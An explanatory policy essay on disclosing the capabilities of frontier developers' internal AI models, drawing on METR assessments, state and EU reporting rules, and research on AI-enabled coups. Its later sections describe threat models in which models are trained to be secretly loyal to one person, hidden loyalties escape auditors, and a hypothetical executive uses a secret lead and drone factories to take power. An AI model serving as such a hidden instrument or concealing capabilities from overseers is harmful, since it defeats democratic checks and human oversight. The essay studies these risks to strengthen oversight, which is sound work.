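# Disclosing frontier AI capability levels: exposing secret leads versus the costs in security and racing

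## Internal AI models and the case for and against revealing how capable they are

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, and there are some they never release. Capability disclosure would require developers to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. Supporters want this mainly to prevent any company from building a secret lead and using it to take power. Opponents expect it to alert foreign rivals, push competitors to race and show thieves what to steal.

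By late 2026, whether to reveal the capabilities of internal models was a practical question. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open since 1859. When a company has a model that far ahead of anything public, someone has to decide who else should know (its board, a regulator, other developers, or everyone), how precisely they should know (an exact test score, or only that the new model is much better than the last), and whether to tell them that day or half a year later.

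### Why the best model stays inside

An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released to the public, and may never release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition makes sense for concerns about accidents in that work, but the narrower one fits capability disclosure better, since anyone can test a released model and its capability level is hardly a secret.

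California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bases its coverage on a measurable quantity, the amount of computation used in training. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as an entity that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company therefore qualifies as a frontier developer from the day training starts, whether or not it ever sells the model.

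Developers spend some of the time before a model's release testing and fixing it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It released Astra in early September, about a month after showing what an internal version could do, Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026). Even then, OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so some of a model's capabilities can remain unavailable to the public after its release.

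Developers also have commercial reasons to keep models internal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) asks why a company would sell competitors the same tools that speed up its own research. Stix and colleagues argue that if a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, the company may gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access. If the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, a developer also benefits from staying silent about its progress, because rivals who don't know they are behind may not speed up. Much of this was prediction in 2025, and Stix and colleagues said that public evidence on internal use was thin. But unlike testing, which is a temporary reason to hold a model back, exclusive use becomes more valuable as models get better at research.

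Some models are never meant for customers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions which it does not intend to release.

### Four things a developer could reveal

A developer could reveal how capable a model is, how it built the model, what it uses the model for, or the model itself. People often call all of these "transparency", although their risks are quite different.

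In August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* revealed what an internal OpenAI model could do without revealing how OpenAI had trained it. The paper presented solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and credited them to "an internal version of Astra". It included machine-checkable certificates and reported that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. In the same month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased Claude had raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Rivals learn from such announcements that this level of capability is within reach and roughly how far behind they are, but they can't use them to copy the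 model. The information also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, but an unreleased Claude had a proof by November.

Information about how a developer built a model is more directly useful to a competitor than information about how capable the model is. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently. A competitor that learns one can use it in its own models without repeating the failed experiments behind it. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. AI Frontiers cites the breach as proof that the threat is real.

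Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that its staff relied "heavily" on an internal model called Model 2 for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks the model carries out on its own) and data generation. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such disclosures let outsiders judge how much damage a faulty model could do inside the company. Charnock and colleagues see the main drawbacks as commercial, since a rival might learn where in the training process a developer uses models, or discover a use it had not thought of.

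Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights, and nobody can undo that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that a company can stop outsiders from misusing a model on its public service by withdrawing it, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. Leaked access is less serious than leaked weights because the developer can revoke it, as xAI could after a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of its internal models in July 2025.

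The dispute over capability disclosure is about whether to reveal how capable internal AI models are. A model's methods, uses and weights matter to this dispute when revealing its capability would help someone discover or obtain them.

### How developers state capability

A capability level is how well a model performs, and the simplest measure of it is a score on one test. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The score is exact, but it covers one narrow skill. Critics complained that OpenAI had withheld the model's architecture, training data and costs, and The Decoder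 described experts who doubted how far the result would carry over to other fields. So disclosing only a capability level tends to prompt demands for the methods too, from people who only want to understand the claim.

A combined index averages many tests into one number. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score as Astra. Anyone following only the index would have seen no advance, even though an internal version of Astra had settled problems a few weeks earlier that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

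Task length is easier to picture. Evaluators give a model software tasks of known difficulty and find the length, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put GPT-5 at around two hours in August 2025 and found that the figure for leading models had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, two hours would grow to nearly ten in sixteen months, so the GPT-5 figure is now out of date. The measure appeals to forecasters because they can extrapolate the trend.

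The speed-up of research, meaning how much faster a developer's own work goes with the model's help, is the measure most closely tied to the worry about secret leads. Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it revealed in April 2026 without a general release, became four times as productive on average. This does not necessarily mean that research went four times as fast, because experiments also have to wait for computing time, which more productive staff do not add.

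A developer can also disclose only a broad capability range, as OpenAI did when it said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Sometimes the developer has no exact figure to give. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected capability gains.

A capability lead is the gap between one developer's best model and its closest rival's, whether or not others know about it. Calculating the lead requires knowing how capable both models are. If only one company discloses its level, the public still can't calculate the lead, but the rival can, because it already knows its own level. Competitors may therefore learn more from a single disclosure than the public does.

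### The proposal of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, put forward an early and influential version of the idea in October 2024. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and later co-wrote the scenario forecast AI 2027, which he described to Lawfare as a month-by-month best guess at how AI would develop. TIME published their article, and the Foundation for American Innovation republished it a day later as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. Kokotajlo and Ball said they disagreed about the bill, but both thought the public knew too little about what the companies were building.

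Their first measure was disclosure of capabilities still in development. A developer would inform the public when it first observed that a model had a "novel and major capability", judged by the developer's own safety plan. It would need to share only that it had reached the capability, not how. It could announce this through the federal AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and might then stay anonymous. Their other measures were publishing the goals and principles that developers train models to follow, publishing a redacted safety case for each model, and protecting whistleblowers. Companies could adopt any of these measures voluntarily, or lawmakers could require them.

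Kokotajlo and Ball argued for disclosure on democratic grounds. Every frontier company had said that AI policy should come out of public deliberation, and they replied that people can't deliberate about systems they don't know exist. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. Kokotajlo and Ball also thought it conceivable that a company could build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, known only to the companies and perhaps the top of the US government. They wrote that this would be a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government."

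A developer that writes its own safety plan also decides what counts as a major capability, and can set a high threshold. Anonymity protects a company from thieves and rivals, but it weakens the republican argument, because citizens would learn that someone had a powerful system without learning whom to watch. With only a handful of frontier developers, people might soon work out which one it was.

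Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition of experts in favour of transparency, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Charnock and colleagues have since listed questions for developers to answer. One of their four top priorities is how, broadly, the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. They concede that outsiders would struggle to check the answers without access to the models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave one outside group, METR, some access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

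### The two claims

The case for disclosure is that a powerful model is dangerous from the moment its developer can use it. A few people inside one company could use it for their own ends, or to build a still better model and extend a lead that nobody else knows about. Stix and colleagues warn that power could accumulate undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions. Courts, legislators, rival companies and voters can resist this only if they know about it in time. Disclosing that a model has reached some level does not reveal its weights or the method behind it.

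The case against disclosure is that the news reaches everyone, including the people most able to exploit it. Competitors who find themselves behind may cut corners to catch up. Foreign intelligence services learn which company has the model worth stealing, when the company may not be able to protect it. METR, which favours more openness, accepts that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some security, and that responsible disclosure need not be immediate. A developer cannot take back an announcement, and a rival or a spy can act on it within weeks, while a legislature may take years.

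## How far internal models run ahead, and what must be reported today

How much a developer has to hide depends on its internal-public gap, the difference in capability between its best internal model and the best model the public can use. METR looked into that gap twice in 2026, first at four companies and later at Anthropic alone. Other evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters and, indirectly, from studies of how far freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones. The laws in force provide little evidence about the gap because they mostly require developers to report on risks and safeguards.

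### What METR found inside the companies

METR carried out the assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report* between mid-February and mid-March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their internal models and private information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could examine models without waiting for a product launch.

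METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the internal agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Examples include rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

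These results describe how capable the internal models were, but not how far ahead of public models they were. METR's executive summary gives no figure for the gap at any of the four companies, and METR tried not to invite capability comparisons between them. The gap can't be calculated by comparing the "days or weeks" result with METR's two-hour figure for GPT-5, a public model, because "days or weeks" applies only to projects that are easy to check.

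*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the later study, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining how fast the company was improving its models. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

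Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise grown at its old rate. In his view, the scores of internal models rule that out. They also raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, a small change next to METR's range of uncertainty. Their evidence about the trend matters more, because sustained faster growth is much more alarming than a single jump.

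METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Months and index points

The gap between two models is commonly stated in months or in points. The gap in months is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level, and the gap in points is the difference between their scores today. These measures can disagree because the leader doesn't improve at a perfectly steady rate and measurements of its scores contain errors.

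Researchers have studied the problem most carefully for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, which would equal nearly seven months at that rate. But Epoch AI found that the average lag was only four months.

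Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch's rule for catching up. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This test is generous because a model that is probably still worse can pass it. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher on the original results, the lag grew from four months to six.

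Jumps in the leader's capability account for some of the rest. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind. The release of a stronger closed model widens the gap in points but doesn't change GLM-5.2's lag in months.

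The same thing can happen between a company's internal and public models. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is less than two points. But Anthropic seems to have made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview, according to an estimate in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* based on Anthropic's own scores. Anyone who judged the gap by the length of the delay would therefore have badly underestimated it, although Anthropic's scores include internal benchmarks and can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

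Faster research widens the gap between internal and public models even if release delays stay the same. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic also held on Epoch's index, a three-month delay would leave public models about seven points behind internal ones, instead of three and a half. Seven points is nearly the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The conversion is rough, but it shows why a stable release schedule is weak evidence that a developer's internal lead is small.

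### What a general index misses

A model that a developer has tuned for its own research may look ordinary on a general index. If a model gains 30 points on one of ten tests and nothing on the others, its simple average rises by only three points. A company that wants help with its own code and experiments has little reason to improve the model on the other nine. GPT-6 Astra's flat index score suggests how much improvement an average can hide.

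Some internal systems never get a score. Epoch's data lists an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but did not release, without an index score. Epoch scores only models with enough public benchmark results. It also acknowledges that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so its "frontier" includes only models that outsiders have been able to test.

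What a model can do also depends on how much computing power it gets. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, reckons that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. Even if that loose figure is wrong, a company that can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, or let it work for weeks, can do things that a customer with the same model cannot. Measuring capability on one copy with little computing power would miss this, and so would any disclosure rule that required only benchmark scores.

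### The open-weight lag as a yardstick

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is a useful comparison because it shows roughly how long only a few developers control a capability after it goes on sale. Epoch estimated the lag at four months, slightly longer than the three-month average it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and four to six months on public ones.

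The figure for public benchmarks is close to Epoch's, so the choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and can keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. Epoch also notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. But private tests can also understate a model's ability. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting services, and a badly configured service can lower a model's scores.

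Later results for particular skills mostly fall between the two figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, from October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Half a year is a reasonable working figure, but it measures the lag behind the best closed models that outsiders can test. The lag behind the best internal model also includes that model's lead over the public ones.

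AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But they can't start until they know about the capability. If a developer uses a model internally for six weeks before revealing it, everyone else loses six weeks of preparation. Earlier disclosure would restore that time, although being told that a model is good at hacking helps a defender much less than being able to use it.

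### What employees told Axios

The strongest public statement about the gap in late 2026 came from the sources who described "far more powerful" unreleased models to Mills. They said that recent breakthroughs in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. The models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

The reported descriptions are testimony, with no test scores or estimates of the lead in months, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of normal progress or several years. The sources are unnamed, and people frightened by a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than others. But Mills spoke to a good number of them, and some of what they described is visible from outside, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Another example is the hundreds of mathematical problems that an unreleased OpenAI model helped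 solve.

The companies did not dispute the gap in their replies to Axios. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Their silence doesn't confirm the gap, since a company may not mind being thought to have powerful models in reserve. Still, so many insiders are unlikely to be wrong about which of their own models was stronger. Their account is good evidence that a substantial gap existed at two companies in November 2026, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap was, and it isn't evidence about Google or Meta.

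### What developers must report about internal models

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to tell the public how capable an unreleased model is. But three sets of rules do cover internal use, according to a guide by Maheshwari and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. All three call for plans to manage the risks of internal use and for reports on the safeguards and remaining risks.

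California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

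The law does not require a test score, a task length or a comparison with the company's public models. A company could report in its summary that the risk is low and describe its safeguards without telling the state whether the model is slightly or vastly better than the last one. The law requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, but deploying means making it available to others, so a model that stays inside the company does not trigger that report. The summaries are also three months apart, while Mythos Preview spent six weeks or more inside Anthropic before it was announced. A model could therefore go from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries.

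New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York receives no reports under it yet. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows fifteen days. A state may first learn of an internal model from an incident report, but only after something has gone wrong. Like SB 53, the act focuses on risk, so a developer would report a capability level to the state only as part of its account of that risk.

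The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to report capability. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally by the time they put the model on the European market, and it must include a general description of the model's capabilities. However, the report goes to the regulator rather than the public, and it is required only for models put on the market, so a model that a company never intends to sell may never get a report of its own. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

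Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a new report arguing that this use was safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. The most sensitive parts, on threats from the company's own staff, would go to regulators in confidence. This would fix the timing problem, because a report would be due when such a model came into use rather than on a fixed date. Regulators would also learn something about capability from receiving a new report, since a developer would write one only after deciding that a model was substantially more capable or riskier.

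A US federal executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system. Access lets officials measure a model's capability themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. But because the 30 days are counted back from release, it isn't obvious how the framework would cover a model that is never released. The public learns very little either way. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

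The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in March 2026, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), companies would have to publish certain information about how they train these models. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and the bill's lead co-sponsor, said he wanted companies to offer some insight into training and testing without giving away their "secret sauce". Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for nearly the reverse, disclosure of capabilities but not of methods.

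Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objected that it seemed designed more to create new ways to sue than to increase transparency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules while critics accuse it of politicization.

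H.R. 8094 followed a White House proposal for a national framework that would override state AI laws. If Congress adopted that proposal without a reporting duty for internal models, California could lose the summaries it now receives. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

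## How a secret lead could be used to take power, and what disclosure would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Tom Davidson, who works at the Oxford research organisation Forethought, and his co-authors consider company executives, heads of state and military officials the most likely to do this, and they think established democracies are at risk too. The paper makes the fullest case that a secret capability lead could end in a power grab, in which a small group seizes or entrenches power by illegitimate means.

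"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" identifies three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could train systems to be secretly loyal to one person and wait for the government to adopt them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. Capability disclosure is most relevant to exclusive access, because a capability level shows how strong a model is but not whom it obeys.

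### From automated research to exclusive access

The argument starts from the premise that once AI can do the work of a developer's researchers, each new model helps to build the next, and the first developer to reach this point moves further ahead of the others. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. About three years separated GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, from ChatGPT. If the developer says nothing, its rivals and the government see only its public models and have no reason to think that its lead has grown.

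Davidson and his co-authors expect access to the strongest AI to become concentrated both between projects and within them. Between projects, the number of competitors could fall because frontier training keeps getting more expensive, because the first company to automate research leaves the others behind, or because a government merges its country's projects into one for security. The leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging their training runs. They acknowledge that some trends work against concentration, such as the falling cost of matching any given level of performance. Those trends have held up well so far, since open-weight models still trail the best public ones by only about half a year. Secrecy helps the leader because competitors and regulators would resist a monopoly sooner if they could see one forming.

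Many employees of AI projects use the newest models today because they need them for their work. If AI does the research, the company can withdraw that access. It may have good safety reasons to restrict the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, citing reasons such as productivity or legal risk. In the extreme case, one person directs the whole AI workforce. Employees who lose access can no longer report what the models can do, so the company can more easily keep those abilities secret as they become more dangerous.

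The few people who still have access could use the AI to hack into a military's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking control of others. Its skill in strategy and persuasion could help them win elections, spread targeted disinformation and find legal loopholes, removing checks on their power one by one. It could also design weapons for automated factories to build, giving them an armed force without human workers who might report it. In each case, the people under threat prepare for the AI they know about. For example, a military that tests its networks against the best public model may wrongly conclude that they are safe.

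The number of AI copies a company can run matters as well as the skill of each one. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company may have enough computing power for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for one human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers at once. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that diverting 1% of a leading developer's computing power could be like having a million clever, hard-working people plotting to seize power.

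A small force can carry out a coup without defeating the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup in 1981, though neither country was a mature democracy. Davidson guesses that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough in the United States, if they could seize key targets and intimidate key people.

All of this is easier if outsiders don't know there is anything to object to. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to disclose the capabilities of models they use only internally. Ideally, developers would make this information public to minimise the risk of a coup. Where that would endanger security or trade secrets, they would still share it with a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors.

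### One company, with and without disclosure

A hypothetical company can illustrate what disclosure might change. The example combines two of Davidson's scenarios, one in which a company outgrows the state and one in which robot factories secretly make drones.

In January, the company finishes automating its research. Its public model is slightly ahead of its rivals', as it was the year before. By May its internal models are three years ahead, measured by the pace of progress before automation, and only the chief executive has unrestricted access to them. He uses 1% of the company's computing power for advice on political strategy. He also sets up a subsidiary to make industrial robots in factories that need no workers. Officials judge the plan by what public models can do, see no military risk and welcome the investment. By October the factories have made 10,000 small drones, and the chief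 executive can threaten the government before it knows he has them.

Now suppose that the law had required the company to report, within weeks, how fast its research was going and how its best internal model compared with its public one. In February it reports that AI does nearly all its research and that progress is several times faster than before. The chief executive may not yet have a plan to seize power, and he wouldn't disclose one if he did. But executives at rival companies can compare the reported pace with their own and see that they will be years behind by summer, so they call their contacts in Congress. A committee asks who is allowed to use the model, and the defence department asks to test its networks against it. When the company proposes its robot factories in May, officials consider what a model three years ahead could design and insist on inspections. The chief executive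 could still try to build drones, but he would have to hide them from the inspectors.

In this scenario, the reported capability level changes which questions people ask, but it takes inspections to stop the secret military build-up. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that government oversight of how powerful a developer's capabilities were would be "a real guard" against such a build-up.

Disclosure might also work before anyone has planned to take power. Davidson pictures the most likely culprit as someone who already has a good deal of power and keeps looking for more. He doubts that this person starts out intending to overthrow the government, and imagines an AI adviser later pointing out a plan that seems foolproof. Someone like that may never try if the opportunity doesn't arise.

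The disclosure version of the story turns out better only if six premises are true:

1. A company's leaders could turn a lead of a few months into political power.
2. Without a disclosure rule, outsiders would learn of the lead too late or not at all.
3. Outsiders would understand from the reported level that they should be worried.
4. They could act in time.
5. The company would report honestly, or someone would catch it lying.
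6. The report would not help somebody else to take power instead.

### Whether a lead of months is enough

At the 2026 pace of progress, a lead of a few months looks too small to take power with. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so four months would bring eight months of progress at the old rate. Davidson's scenario requires progress at nine times the old rate, and it begins only when AI does all the research. The internal agents METR assessed in early 2026 were also comparatively weak at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are skills a plotter would need.

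Davidson has doubts about whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said this route was "a lot less clear" than making the military's AI loyal to the head of state. He thinks the obvious use of a lead would be to get advice on how to place loyal AI systems throughout the government and the military. Without them, the plotter would need something like an automated factory that quickly produced overwhelming weapons, which Davidson thinks would work only if some of the more science-fictional claims about superintelligent AI are true.

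A company starts with exclusive access to its own models, but it faces technical hurdles that a president does not. It would have to hide its models' loyalty to it, whereas a president can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. If anyone had kept a copy of the weights, an auditor with a better test might discover the deception years later. The company's general-purpose model also wouldn't control the weapons directly. Davidson expects a modern military to run hundreds of specialised AI systems, which contractors would review and the armed forces would already be checking for Chinese interference. He doesn't know whether a company could keep hidden control of so many different systems.

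He also told 80,000 Hours that he doubts an AI could convince any given person of any given conclusion, and that vastly superhuman political strategy isn't what he mainly expects.

Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup, but the past is a limited guide here. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to operate their weapons, and they have had competitors. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a developer with a large enough AI lead would have no effective competitors.

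A lead of months is therefore probably too short to take over a country like the United States directly. It might be long enough to start a plan that succeeds years later, such as building hidden loyalties into a model that goes on to design military systems. If so, disclosure matters most early, before anyone has visibly used the lead.

### Whether outsiders would learn anyway

Staff are the most likely source of a leak. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that if a company asked its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the request would backfire. Ordinary secrets get out too, as when Axios's sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, added that researchers often move between companies and take general knowledge with them.

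But these leaks revealed little about the size of the lead, and they happened while the companies still employed many researchers who used the models. If AI replaced most of those researchers, far fewer people would know enough to leak anything. Davidson points out that one person with the right access might not need accomplices.

Investors might also hear of a lead, because a company that needs huge sums for chips has a reason to show them its best results. But it can do so in confidence, and people who own part of the company profit from its lead, so they have little reason to warn the public.

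The companies also publish some of what their models can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their mathematical results in August 2026. But they choose what to announce, and a company with something to hide could stop announcing results. Today, a disclosure rule would add only moderately to what the public learns, mainly by making the information earlier and more precise. It would add much more in the future that worries Davidson, where few humans work on AI and the leading company prefers to keep its progress secret.

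### What outsiders could tell from a level

A legislator can learn almost nothing about the risk of a coup from a model's eight-point gain on a benchmark index. Reports that AI now does nearly all of a company's research, or that a model can break into well-defended military networks, are far easier to understand. Davidson and colleagues single out five kinds of capability that others should know about: AI research, military research, cyber offence, strategy and persuasion.

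Some of these capabilities are hard to measure. Software and mathematics give quick, automatic feedback, while a political plan takes months to play out and cannot be rerun. Davidson makes this point about training AI in strategy, a skill he expects to come later than coding. It also applies to testing, so a company could honestly report a precise score for hacking but have no reliable score for political strategy.

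Officials would need help interpreting the results. Davidson and his co-authors want independent auditors to have deep enough access to verify what companies report, so that people without technical training can rely on it. If one company gets far ahead, outsiders may no longer have the expertise to audit it, which is a reason to set up the audits while several companies are still close in capability.

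Even a reported capability level that everyone understands doesn't show how a company is using its model. Two companies could report identical capabilities when one lets a thousand employees use its model and records every request, while the other gives its chief executive unrestricted access and keeps no records. The second company would be much more dangerous. The level also wouldn't reveal whether a developer had trained its model to serve one person.

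Davidson and his co-authors accept this limitation. Besides capability levels, they want companies to disclose who uses their models, for what, and with how much computing power. They also want disclosure of the documents that set out how the models should behave, the safeguards against coups, and the company's own assessment of the risk. Capability levels are useful mainly because outsiders can use them to judge when the other information is urgently needed.

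Disclosure would help less against a head of state who acts openly. Davidson thinks that a president could stage a coup without a secret model, by insisting that military robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders. The dispute would then be about whom the robots should obey, and everybody might know how capable they were.

### Whether anyone could act in time

How fast outsiders could respond depends on who they are.

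| Who | What they could do | What could hold them up |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Refuse to help, or alert the board, regulators and the press | Fear of retaliation, and loss of access as AI takes over their work |
| Journalists | Tell the public and prompt other people to speak | Dependence on sources inside the company |
| Rival companies | Check the leader's systems with their own AI, and offer the military a second supplier | A gap too wide for their models to be of use |
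| Government agencies | Inspect facilities, and test or restrict the systems they buy | Political leaders who side with the company |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, demand information and pass laws | Lobbying, and months or years of procedure |
| Courts | Stop unlawful conduct or break up a monopoly | The need for a legal case, and years of litigation |

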